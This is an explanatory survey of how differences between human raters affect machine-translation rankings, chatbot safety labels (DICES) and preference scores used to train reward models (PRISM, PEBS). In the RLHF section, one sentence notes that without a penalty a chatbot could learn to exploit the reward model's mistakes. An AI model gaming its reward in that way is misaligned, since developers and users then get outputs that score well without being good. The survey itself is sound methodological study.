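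Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, found signs of this problem in real rankings. WMT gave raters tasks of about 100 segments and ranked the systems by average z-score. If z-scores corrected only for differences between raters, removing one system would not change the order of the others. Knowles tested this by removing the top system from each ranking and standardising the remaining scores again.

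In 21 rankings, raters had judged isolated segments, and almost every task had included all the systems. None of these rankings changed order. In another 25, raters had judged segments in the context of whole documents, so a task often couldn't fit every system. The order changed in 17 of these. Many changes were small, such as two close systems swapping places. But in the 2020 Chinese–English ranking, the winner had been significantly better than every other system, and it no longer was after Knowles lowered the scores of the human translations.

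This may be partly because some of WMT's data identified only the task, not the rater. The z-scores for that data were therefore calculated separately for each task, and a batch of 100 segments can easily contain unusually good translations or easy texts.

This helps explain why z-scores did well in Riley and colleagues' unconstrained simulations. When a rater gets many translations at random, the mix is usually close to the overall mix, so most of the difference between raters' means comes from severity.

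Knowles suggested having all raters score a common calibration set and using their scores to calculate each person's mean and standard deviation. WMT collected such data in 2022, and *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* (Knowles and Lo, 2025) uses it to show that even small interface features can affect scores. A calibration set is therefore most useful if it closely resembles the rest of the work, as the shifting colour borders also suggested.

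### One rating or two?

With a fixed budget, rating each translation twice means rating half as many texts. Riley and colleagues compared the two designs and found that studies with one rating per translation were consistently more stable.

A simple model explains why. Let T be the variance of the true difference between two systems from text to text, and E the variance of the error when one rater compares them on one text. With n texts and r raters per text, the estimated average difference has this variance:

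variance = T/n + E/(n × r)

The budget fixes n × r, so the second term is the same however the comparisons are divided, but halving n doubles the first term. Suppose T and E are both 4 and the budget allows 200 comparisons. Assigning one rater to each of 200 texts gives a variance of 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04, while assigning two raters to each of 100 texts gives 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06.

Riley and colleagues say the choice depends on whether raters or texts add more noise. In this model, that affects only how much a second rating reduces precision. Two ratings are never better, provided that raters' errors on different texts are independent.

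The advice assumes that new texts are available at little extra cost and that the aim is to rank systems by their average over many texts. The raters in the study were also experienced professionals. Riley and colleagues cite earlier work with non-experts that needed at least 15 ratings per item to get accurate scores. Someone who needs a reliable score for each translation, for example to train scoring software, may also need several ratings of each. Without any repeated ratings, researchers can't measure agreement or easily spot a careless rater. They also can't see disagreement about individual items, which may itself be of interest in work on chatbot safety.

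### Showing the translations together

In Riley and colleagues' study, one person rated all the translations of a text but saw them one at a time. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) kept the same-rater assignment and the z-scores, and tested whether showing two translations side by side helps. Three annotators rated each text in every format.

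Showing annotators two systems' translations side by side had its biggest effect on whether they treated the same error alike in both. They marked the same words in both translations 68% of the time for Chinese–English and 79% for English–German, compared with only 27% and 45% when they saw one translation at a time. Assigning the same rater to both systems therefore still leaves a lot of inconsistency within each rater, which can make one system look better than another.

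Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between annotators, rose less, from 0.22 to 0.25 for Chinese–English and from 0.23 to 0.36 for English–German. Having annotators choose the better translation without marking errors cost about a third less but gave an alpha of only 0.24 for both language pairs.

Song and colleagues left out every segment rated by one Chinese–English annotator who marked far more errors than the others, which removed 157 of the 377 segments. This discarded a lot of data for little benefit, because the annotator's general harshness would have largely cancelled out in comparisons between systems, and the consistency results were similar with those segments included.

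Song and colleagues' method compares two translations, but an evaluation may include ten or more. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) showed professional translators one to four Japanese translations at a time. The translators marked errors and scored each translation from 0 to 100. Each translator still saw all the translations of a text, spread over several screens.

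| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Average difference between two annotators | Average difference between one annotator's repeats | Stability of ranking (tau) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 0.802 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 0.786 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 0.813 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 0.797 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing annotators three translations at a time. This clearly saves time (31%), but the gains in quality are less clear. Annotators agreed more with each other than when they saw one translation at a time, but they were no more consistent with themselves, and the ranking was barely more stable. They also marked fewer errors per segment (1.5 instead of 1.9).

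Showing translations together can create a new bias, because a translation may look worse next to a better one. The effect was small, about half a point out of 100, and randomly choosing which systems share a screen spreads it across systems. Annotators said they could handle at most two to four translations at once. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) nevertheless had them evaluate eight Russian translations at once.

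### What WMT does now

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) describes a mixture of these methods. In each task, which took about an hour, one person rated translations from several systems. For most language pairs, annotators marked errors and then gave a score from 0 to 100. Two annotators rated each of these segments, partly to measure agreement and partly because developers of automatic scoring software need good labels for individual segments. The two language pairs that used penalty points had only one rating per segment.

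Every annotator who gave scores from 0 to 100 also completed the same control task, which makes it possible to estimate each person's bias. The official scores are still plain averages. Correlations between annotators on the control task ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, but correlations don't measure severity.

For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to show annotators several translations at once. People would evaluate almost every system, with weaker systems receiving fewer ratings as the work went on. The organisers appear to have kept to the plan, since Machine Translate's conference schedule page, *WMT26*, lists their overview paper as "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

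Rating fewer translations from weak systems saves money, but it can leave some rater differences uncancelled. Suppose a weak system is dropped halfway through the texts, and the people who rate the remaining texts score everything 10 points lower. The strong systems' plain averages would then fall by 5 points, while the weak system's would stay the same. Comparing two systems only on texts where people rated both would prevent this.

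WMT (2026) also uses its ratings in a new task for software that detects error-free translations. It counts a segment as error-free if the annotator marked no errors and gave it at least 85 points. A severe annotator may give 80 to a translation that a lenient one gives 90, so the label can depend on who rated it. Same-rater assignment keeps this difference from affecting the ranking of the systems, but not from affecting the labels.

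## Chatbot safety labels: disagreement that may not be error

Translation researchers try to cancel out differences between raters so they can rank systems. When people judge whether a chatbot's reply is safe, those differences may be worth knowing, because people can sincerely disagree about what is harmful. To make such disagreement easier to study, *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) published safety judgements from unusually large and varied groups of raters.

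### A hundred opinions on each conversation

DICES contains two sets of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In the larger set, 173 raters in India and the United States judged 990 conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings. In the smaller set, 123 American raters each judged all 350 conversations, a rare fully crossed design.

For the smaller set, raters answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, such as whether it could lead to serious harm or contained misinformation. A rater's overall verdict was "unsafe" if they answered "yes" to any question, and "unsure" if they never answered "yes" but answered "unsure" at least once.

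This rule magnifies small differences between raters. A rater with a 1% chance of saying "yes" to each question will call 15% of conversations unsafe (1 − 0.99¹⁶), while one with a 5% chance will call 56% of them unsafe. The calculation assumes that the 16 answers are independent. Real answers are correlated, so the effect is weaker in practice.

Overall, just over 60% of the verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". In one conversation, the user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to wait. Of 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters.

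Safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of them. In most of these cases (30% of all conversations), the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". This imbalance suggests the experts had a lower threshold for calling a conversation unsafe, although they may also have recognised dangers that the other raters missed.

### A term for every rater

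Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed both sets together, with 252 raters, 1,340 conversations and about 101,000 verdicts. They used a multilevel model, which has separate terms for individual raters and individual conversations:

perceived risk = rater + conversation + demographic terms + noise

The rater says "unsafe" if the perceived risk is above an upper threshold, "safe" if it is below a lower one, and "unsure" in between. The rater term is an offset, and a strict rater readily says "unsafe". The rater and conversation terms are random effects, so the model treats them as draws from normal distributions and estimates their widths. It also shrinks each rater's estimate towards the average.

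The noise has a standard deviation of 1, so the other terms are measured in standard deviations of the noise. Homan and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, which is a mistake for a probit model, but taking logarithms recovers the original units.

Without demographic terms, the standard deviation is 0.85 for raters and 0.89 for conversations. Squaring these and adding 1 for the noise gives a total variance of 2.51, of which raters account for 28%, conversations for 32% and noise for 40%. Differences between raters therefore matter almost as much as differences between conversations. In the Berkeley hate speech data, by contrast, comments varied over three times as much as raters. One likely reason is that the DICES conversations are more alike, since they all come from attempts to provoke a chatbot.

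If an average rater has a 30% chance of calling a particular conversation unsafe, a rater one standard deviation stricter has a 63% chance, and a rater one standard deviation more lenient has a 9% chance.

Raters also differed in how strongly they responded to harmfulness. For conversations that experts had graded for harmfulness, one version of the model included a separate slope for each rater, measuring their sensitivity to the grade. The slopes averaged 0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.16, so a rater one standard deviation below average responds about half as much to a more harmful conversation as a rater one standard deviation above.

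### How much demographics explain

The table shows the main demographic effects, again for a conversation that has a 30% chance of an "unsafe" verdict from the comparison group:

| Group | Compared with | Effect (95% interval) | Chance of "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Asian | white | +1.12 (0.78 to 1.48) | 73% |
| Indigenous | white | +0.82 (0.21 to 1.44) | 62% |
| Black | white | +0.13 (−0.24 to 0.53) | 35% |
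| East Asian | white | −0.64 (−1.01 to −0.27) | 12% |
| Women | men | +0.22 (−0.02 to 0.46) | 38% |
| Generation X or older | Generation Z | −0.57 (−0.71 to −0.43) | 14% |

(One sentence in the paper has older raters giving fewer "safe" verdicts, but its estimates and its graph show the opposite.)

Homan and colleagues conclude that race has no clear effect by itself. They base this on a model with interactions, where the term for each race describes only a reference group, such as men with a college degree. The simpler model behind the table shows clear differences by race. The South Asian effect may partly reflect nationality, because many raters lived in India and the model has no term for country.

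The paper emphasises the interactions. For example, East Asian women called fewer conversations unsafe than the separate effects of race and gender would predict. Indigenous raters' chance of saying "unsafe" rose by 33 percentage points, from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extremely harmful ones, while white raters' chance rose by 11 points. But there were only ten Indigenous raters, and adding all the interactions improved the model's predictive score by just 25 units of log probability over tens of thousands of verdicts.

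If demographics explained much of the difference between individuals, adding them should shrink the variance of the rater terms. That variance was 0.71 without demographics, 0.81 with the main effects and 0.65 with the interactions as well. Effects as large as those in the table would be expected to change it more. This may be partly because the models with demographics seem to omit the 44 raters who didn't report their race. The total prediction error of these models is 16% lower, about what dropping 17% of the raters would produce. These figures are therefore not a reliable measure of how much of the difference between individuals demographics explain.

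Other studies suggest that group membership explains only a small share of the differences between raters. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) fitted similar models to several safety datasets. Adding the raters' cultural zones improved the fit for most datasets but reduced the variance between raters by only about 5% on average. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) found that women rated images as more harmful than men did, but a randomly chosen woman's score would exceed a randomly chosen man's only 55% of the time.

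A rater's other ratings are much more informative than their demographics. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict individual ratings in the larger DICES set and three other large datasets. Showing the model some of a rater's other ratings clearly improved its predictions on all four. Demographics added very little, except in a survey of political opinions.

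Sorensen and colleagues also sorted the DICES raters into groups with similar values. Two groups preserved 60% of the usable information about raters, and eight preserved about as much as a separate description of each person. The researchers suggest that most raters may fall into a few types. But a single continuous scale of strictness would give much the same result, because splitting a normal distribution at its average preserves 64% of the variance (2/π), and eight well-chosen groups preserve over 96%.

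### Four explanations for the same offset

Suppose the model finds that one rater is much more lenient than average. In the lynching conversation, at least four things could explain that rater's "safe" verdict:

| Explanation | Why the rater said "safe" | What might change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The rater skimmed the text or didn't know what lynching was | Pointing out what the rater missed |
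| Different threshold | The rater finds the reply as offensive as others do, but keeps "unsafe" for worse cases | Agreed examples of where the line is |
| Different value | The rater thinks only replies that could lead to physical harm are unsafe | Perhaps nothing |
| Habit | The rater sees a good case for both verdicts and usually picks "safe" when that happens | Allowing both answers |

If the same explanation applies to many conversations, each row produces a stable offset, and the ratings alone can't show which row is right.

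Asking people about their disagreements helps, but it doesn't always establish the cause. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context, annotators sorted their disagreements into four categories: errors, cases where the different answers were all correct, disagreements that followed directly from an earlier one about the same comment, and disagreements that fitted none of these. The researchers found many cases hard to classify because a disagreement about one label often depended on another.

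### Correct the offset or keep it?

Psychometricians, who design and analyse tests, usually try to remove a rater's offset. In the exam for tissue technicians, a candidate could fail because of harsh judges, and few people would defend that result. By the same reasoning, a chatbot shouldn't appear safer because lenient people happened to rate it.

Perspectivists object that exam judges are supposed to apply an agreed standard, and that people have no such standard for what is offensive or harmful. Aroyo and colleagues avoid calling differences between raters "bias" and argue that developers shouldn't remove them by default. On this view, adjusting every rater to the panel's average treats the average opinion as the truth. If strict raters are strict because they have experienced the harm, the correction removes the information the developer most needs.

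A psychometrician can reply that estimating a rater's offset doesn't discard it, since the analyst can report it alongside the corrected scores. When every rater scores every conversation, subtracting offsets from numerical scores leaves each conversation's average unchanged, as it did for the video clips. Correcting for offsets matters more when raters see different conversations, or when the developer wants to know how many people would object. If 30% of people would call a reply unsafe only because they are stricter than the rest, correcting for strictness could make it look as if nobody objects.

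Perspectivists also have to decide which disagreement to discard. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters from the smaller set, some for working suspiciously fast and others for giving every conversation the same label. Looking for identical labels is a sensible check for carelessness, but a rater who sincerely found all the replies safe would fail it too. Homan and colleagues' first screening step also flagged raters who disagreed with others unusually often, although someone inspected their answers before removing them. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere beliefs from errors needs more work.

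How to treat a persistent difference between raters depends on what they were asked. If they were asked whether a reply breaks a written policy, someone who knows the policy can often say who is right, and a persistent offset is probably a misunderstanding. If they were asked whether people would feel harmed by the reply, each rater's threshold is part of the answer. DICES includes both kinds of question, such as one about theories that are "demonstrably false" and others about harm and hatred.

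### When both answers seem reasonable

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) is about the last row of the table, habit. In the paper, "rating indeterminacy" means that a rater considers more than one answer to an item reasonable, because the context is missing or the instructions are vague. Most rating forms still make the rater pick one.

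Suppose two raters agree that 20% of replies are clearly unsafe, 50% are clearly safe and 30% could reasonably go either way. Rater A marks 90% of the unclear replies as unsafe, and rater B marks 10%. A therefore marks 47% of all replies as unsafe (20 + 27) and B marks 23% (20 + 3), even though they have the same view of every reply.

Forced choices alone can't show how often a rater considered both answers reasonable. A rater who marks 35% of replies as unsafe may have found every case clear, or may have found 20% clearly unsafe and marked half of another 30% that were unclear. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal which answers raters considered reasonable only if the form has a separate option for every possible combination of answers. A yes/no question therefore needs a third option, with an instruction to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. The "unsure"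 option in DICES doesn't quite serve this purpose, because a rater might also choose it after failing to understand the conversation.

The alternative is to let raters select every answer they consider reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters when choosing a language model to replace human raters. They compared eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity and factual consistency. On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's forced choices, and Mistral Small ranked seventh. When the researchers allowed for several reasonable answers, Mistral Small came first and Claude's decisions matched people's 30% less well.

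The language models differed greatly in how they resolved unclear cases. In ratings of summary fluency, for example, a model that chose the negative answer had an estimated 0.1 to 0.53 probability, depending on the model, of also accepting the positive answer as reasonable.

The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues didn't know which answers the human raters had considered reasonable. They tried a range of assumptions based on the language models' behaviour. The results show that forced choices can lead to a poor selection, but not how often they do. Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting both kinds of answer on a small sample. In their simulations, 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as complete data.

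Their method also assumes that people resolve unclear cases in broadly the same way. If people's habits differ, as A's and B's do, the analyst would need paired answers from each rater to tell habits from opinions.

### Resampling whole raters

Whether or not a rater's offset is error, it affects how confident an analyst can be in a comparison between two models. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by repeatedly resampling existing ratings.

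They sampled conversations and raters from DICES in two ways. In the first, they used one randomly drawn panel of raters for every conversation, so a strict rater stayed strict throughout. In the second, they drew new raters for each conversation, which broke the link between one person's answers. For each sample, they also simulated two models. One answered like a new panel of raters, and the other did the same but with 30% of its answers scrambled. A good test should show that the first model is better.

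With 5,000 labels, the p-value for accuracy (how often the model's most common label matched the raters') was 0.045 when the researchers tracked raters across conversations and 0.019 when they didn't. Ignoring who gave each rating made the evidence look stronger than it was.

These 5,000 labels came from a shared panel of 40 raters, who each labeled all 125 conversations. Adding conversations doesn't shrink the raters' average offset, which has a standard deviation of 0.85/√40 = 0.13. Simulating a new panel for each conversation reduces this to about 0.01, but only by treating the labels as if they came from thousands of different people.

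Both p-values are below the usual cutoff of 0.05, but tracking mattered more when the two models were closer. With 20% of the answers scrambled, accuracy reached significance at 25,000 labels without tracking but did not reach it with tracking even at 50,000, the largest number tested.

The researchers also used a set of social media comments in which the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch. Resampling whole batches raised the number of labels needed from 500 to 2,500 for accuracy and three other measures, and from 500 to 1,000 for three more. The fivefold increase is approximate because the study tested only certain numbers of labels. The true requirement rose from between 250 and 500 labels to between 1,000 and 2,500, so it grew by a factor of between two and ten.

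These budgets are a poor guide for planning a real study. The simulated models behave like panels of people, each with their own offset, whereas a real language model may be consistently strict or lenient. Pandita and colleagues also had to reuse the same few raters many times when simulating large panels. The general finding, that ignoring raters' identities exaggerates the evidence, doesn't depend on these details.

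### More conversations or more raters?

Riley and colleagues advised spending a fixed budget on more texts, with one rating for each translation, when the aim is to rank translation systems. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, say that researchers often need more than ten raters per item when the aim is to capture the range of human opinion.

Suppose people split 70–30 between "safe" and "unsafe" on a conversation. Model A predicts a 70–30 split and model B predicts 95–5. Both get the majority label right, so they score the same on accuracy. Total variation, which adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares, is 0 for A and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for B. But calculating it for this conversation requires knowing that the split is 70–30, which can't be learned from a single rating.

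Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated the choice between labeling more items and using more raters per item for several datasets, without tracking which rater gave which label. On data resembling DICES, detecting the worse of two models by accuracy took at least 1,000 labels, and one rater per conversation worked best. Detecting it by total variation took only 500 labels, with 80 raters per conversation.

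Those 500 labels cover six conversations, far too few to represent the range of things people discuss with a chatbot. The case for large panels also depends on the statistic. For total variation on the DICES-like data, seven raters per conversation gave the narrowest confidence interval, not 80. In another simulation, with 2,500 labels on toxic comments, the better model scored better on total variation 86% of the time with one rater per comment, 77% with ten and 87% with 250, so ten is not a natural cutoff for comparing models.

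A better reason for larger panels is that small ones describe opinion poorly. If 30% of people would call a conversation unsafe, random panels would perform as follows:

| Raters | Standard error of the estimated share | Chance that nobody says "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26 points | 34% |
| 5 | 20 points | 17% |
| 10 | 14 points | 3% |
| 40 | 7 points | under 0.1% |

With five raters, a sizeable minority goes unnoticed about one time in six. Ten raters are usually enough to detect it, but measuring its size takes many more. Disagreement is also common on seemingly harmless material. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) had five people rate each comment in a large set. Among comments with a median rating of "not at all toxic", all five raters agreed on only 28%.

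If the same ten people rate everything, their average strictness has a standard deviation of 0.85/√10 = 0.27. A panel one standard deviation stricter than average would raise a 30% chance of an "unsafe" verdict to about 40%. When money is short, Homan and colleagues recommend having each person rate fewer conversations so that more people can rate each one. This gives a better estimate of how the public would judge the chatbot overall, but raters' offsets no longer cancel in comparisons between conversations.

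## Preference scores for training chatbots: calibrating each rater's use of the scale

Developers also use human judgements to train chatbots, where a rater's offset often cancels out by itself. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) presents one of the few public datasets that let researchers study this rater by rater. The team surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries, 1,396 of whom then talked with 21 language models about topics they chose themselves.

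Up to four models answered each person's opening message. The person rated each answer on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded the position as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The top-scoring model then continued the conversation, giving two answers to rate at each turn. This produced 68,371 scores, about 49 per person, with a mean of 65.1 and a standard deviation of 29.3. The scores cluster at the two ends of the slider (1 and 100) and at its starting position (50).

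Because people wrote their own messages, two people rarely scored the same answer, so PRISM has little linkage between raters.

### From choices to a reward model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard way to train a reward model like the one behind OpenAI's summaries. It uses choices between two answers to the same message, and assumes that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the model's scores for them, called rewards:

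P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

A difference of 1 gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Without the penalty, the chatbot could learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

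Scores are easy to turn into choices, since the answer with the higher score wins. This is one reason Kirk and colleagues collected scores.

### Why the offset cancels

Suppose a rater's score for an answer is:

score = slope × reward + offset + taste for this answer + noise

Subtracting the rater's score for B from the same rater's score for A gives:

difference = slope × (reward of A − reward of B) + (taste for A − taste for B) + noise

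The offset has disappeared because it was in both scores. In the following example, A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 1, and there is no noise:

| Rater | Slope | Offset | Score for A | Score for B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 10 | 50 | 70 | 60 | +10 |
| Severe | 10 | 30 | 50 | 40 | +10 |
| Compresses the scale | 5 | 50 | 60 | 55 | +5 |
| Dislikes A's bullet points (−15) | 10 | 50 | 55 | 60 | −5 |

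The severe rater chooses A by the same margin as the typical rater. The rater who compresses the scale also chooses A, but noise can overturn that choice more easily. If the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 10 for both raters, the typical rater chooses A 84% of the time and the compressing rater 69%. If the compressing rater's noise is halved along with the slope, that rater also chooses A 84% of the time, so a slope affects choices only through its size relative to the noise. Of the three differences between raters, only taste can reverse a choice when there is no noise.

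The cancellation fails if the two scores come from different people. It also fails at the ends of the slider, because a very lenient rater may give both answers 100 and record no preference.

### Do comparisons agree better than single ratings?

Comparing two responses removes offsets, so people might agree more on comparisons than on ratings. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course. The annotators rated single responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the same responses in pairs. Two people judged each of the 720 pairs in both formats.

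Annotators agreed to about the same degree in both formats. Converting the single ratings into preferences gives a kappa of 0.38, against 0.40 for direct choices. Two annotators had the same preference 54% of the time with single ratings and 59% with direct choices. They had opposite preferences 14% and 19% of the time, and in the remaining cases at least one of them had no preference. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for the unconverted single ratings and 0.43 for strength of preference in the paired format, but these two figures are less comparable because single ratings also reflect whatever raises or lowers the quality of both responses in a pair.

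Turning one person's ratings into a preference already removes that person's offset, so the fairer comparison shows only that asking for a direct choice adds little. The bigger benefit of pairs is that developers can use them without estimating offsets.

The same person's preferences in the two formats matched 60% of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the formats may measure different things. But nobody repeated a task in the same format, so the mismatch could also be occasion noise.

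### Shrinking each rater's line

Anyone who wants to predict the scores themselves still has to deal with offsets. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, proposes a correction that leaves the reward model as it is and adds two numbers for each rater. PEBS stands for "per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage" and works in three steps:

1. Train one reward model on everyone's choices.
2. For each rater, fit a straight line that predicts their scores from the model's rewards. The line has a slope and an offset.
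3. Shrink each rater's slope and offset towards the averages for all raters.

The third step guards against bad luck in small samples. A rater whose first five scores are low may be severe or may have been unlucky with the answers. The method keeps this fraction of the rater's departure from the average:

weight = variance between raters / (variance between raters + sampling variance of this rater's estimate)

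Suppose true offsets have a variance of 100 between raters, and one rater's scores vary around their line with a variance of 400. If the slope is known, an offset estimated from n ratings has a sampling variance of 400/n. After five ratings this is 80, so the weight is 100/180 = 0.56, and a raw offset of +15 shrinks to +8.3. The last two columns give the average squared error of the raw and shrunk estimates:

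| Ratings | Weight | Raw offset of +15 becomes | Error of raw offset | Error of shrunk offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 3.0 | 400 | 80 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 8.3 | 80 | 44 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 12.5 | 20 | 17 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 13.9 | 8 | 7 |

Assuming that everyone has the average offset would give an error of 100, so after a single rating, using the raw offset is much worse than making no correction. After 50 ratings, shrinkage hardly matters.

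"Empirical Bayes" means that the analyst estimates the variance between raters from the same data. In the example, raw offsets based on five ratings would have a variance of about 180. Subtracting the 80 due to sampling leaves 100 as the estimated variance between raters. Multilevel models, like the one for the DICES safety labels, shrink estimates of rater offsets in much the same way.

The PRISM values are close to those in the example. Raj estimated a variance of 115.7 for the offsets, or a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the scores varied around the predictions with a standard deviation of 23.5. The estimated offset for a rater with 49 ratings is therefore about 91% of their raw offset.

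### What calibration gained

Raj tested PEBS on the 1,394 PRISM participants with at least six ratings, by hiding a fifth of each person's scores at a time and predicting them from the rest:

| Method | Typical error (points) | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| One line for all raters | 25.52 | – |
| A line for each rater, no shrinkage | 23.73 | 7.02% |
| Shrunk slopes only | about 25.3 | 0.74% |
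| Shrunk offsets only | about 23.6 | 7.46% |
| PEBS (both) | 23.33 | 8.58% |

Offsets account for most of the gain. They help even when the rewards are randomly shuffled, because knowing that a rater usually gives about 50 helps predict their score without any information about the answer.

An error of 23 points is still large. PEBS removed about 16% of the squared error, and even knowing the offsets perfectly would remove only about 18% (115.7 out of 25.52²). The remaining error comes from raters' tastes, occasion noise and the reward model's mistakes.

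The offset PEBS estimates for a rater may partly reflect the questions they ask, not just their severity. A reward model trained on choices between answers to the same message can't learn that answers to one message are better overall than answers to another, because any constant added to both answers' scores cancels. So if someone keeps asking questions that chatbots answer badly, their low scores will look like severity. This doesn't matter for predicting that person's scores, but it would matter if an analyst used the offsets to compare chatbots rated by different people.

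A second dataset, PluriHarms, avoids this problem. It has 15,000 harm ratings from 100 people on 150 prompts, so apparently each person rated every prompt. PEBS reduced the error there by 9.66%. But correcting only the offsets or only the slopes made predictions worse, so the dominance of offsets in PRISM may not extend to other datasets.

### An hour's worth of stability

Raj also used the first 80% of each PRISM participant's ratings to predict the last 20%. The gain was 7.55%, nearly as large as with random splits, which suggests that people's use of the scale was stable.

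But the test covers very little time. Kirk and colleagues collected the data over a month, but each participant needed only about 70 minutes on average, including the survey. The average participant had 5.7 conversations of about nine minutes each, so the last ratings typically came less than an hour after the first. A passing mood could therefore account for the stability, except among the few people who spread the task over several sessions.

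A harder test is to predict the scores in a conversation from the same person's other conversations. The gain falls to 5.88%, and to 4.70% with offsets alone. Scores from one conversation share a topic and usually a chatbot, so with random splits some of the apparent rater effect is probably due to the conversation. The 5.88% gain is the best guide to how well PEBS would predict a rater's scores in a new conversation.

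Raj then checked whether demographics could replace the individual estimates, comparing raters' slopes and offsets by age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English. After correction for multiple tests, only gender was related to either measure. It explained 1.8% of the variance in offsets, equivalent to a difference of about 3 points between the averages of two equally large groups. So a developer who wants to know how someone uses the slider has to collect ratings from that person.

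### Where calibration doesn't help

The calibrated reward model is no better at predicting which of two answers a rater prefers. It was right on 68.34% of pairs both before and after calibration. A line with a positive slope never changes the order of two rewards, so this result follows from the method. (One rater's shrunk slope was slightly negative, too rare a case to affect the total.)

Raj argues that calibration still matters because training uses the size of the rewards as well as their order. On held-out pairs, the predicted probabilities improved by 5.7% in log-likelihood. The median improvement was close to zero, and Raj attributes the gain to a minority of raters with unusual offsets. But offsets cancel in these pairs, so the gain must come from the slopes.

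Offsets should not matter when training the chatbot either. Adding 10 points to every reward raises the average reward of every possible chatbot by 10, so the best one stays the same. Slopes do matter, because doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving the penalty that keeps the chatbot near its earlier behaviour. In one of Raj's experiments, training collapsed with the original rewards but not with the calibrated ones, though rescaling the original rewards might also have kept training stable.

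Raj reports a larger benefit from relabeling the pairs with the calibrated rewards and training new models on the relabeled pairs. Accuracy on pairs from new raters rose by 8.8 percentage points for one model and 12.9 for another. Since calibration preserves the order of two answers, the uncalibrated reward model should have produced almost the same labels. The benefit may therefore come from replacing noisy human labels with a model's predictions.

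PEBS also needs at least five ratings per person. With about three, it predicted worse than a single line for everyone. Shrinkage with the correct variances would never do worse on average, as the example shows, so the variances or slopes estimated from so few ratings were probably inaccurate. Without shrinkage, individual lines needed 20 ratings per person to predict as well as the single line.

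Predictions got worse for 28.1% of raters. A correction can't do much for someone whose offset is already close to average, so whether it seems to help them is a matter of chance. A rough calculation with PRISM's variances and 49 ratings each suggests that about 30% of raters would appear worse off for this reason alone. Raj raises the more serious concern that the method shrinks the estimated offsets of people with few ratings the most. If those people come mainly from underrepresented groups, it will make the groups look more average than they are.

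The worst results came when Raj changed the base model, the language model from which the reward model is built. Errors rose by 171% with Llama-3-8B and 110% with Yi-1.5-34B but fell by 42% with Phi-3-medium. This test used a dataset that doesn't identify its raters, so Raj treated five qualities, such as coherence and verbosity, as five raters. The test shows that the procedure can fail badly, but it reveals little about differences between people. On PRISM and PluriHarms, PEBS reduced the error with all three base models that Raj tried.

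### Is there a settled preference to calibrate?

All these methods assume that raters have lasting preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small direct test. Participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions, one written with access to facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again and preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. Agreement was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", but with so few pairs this difference could be due to chance.

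If people choose their usual favourite with probability p each time, they make the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 68% when p is 0.8. A reward model that always predicted each person's favourite would then match only 80% of the labels. The true figure may be a little higher, because some people may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

Preferences seem less stable than the similarity ratings in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, where no repeat rating changed by more than one point. Both scales had five points, but at least 12 of the 75 repeat preference ratings changed by two or more.

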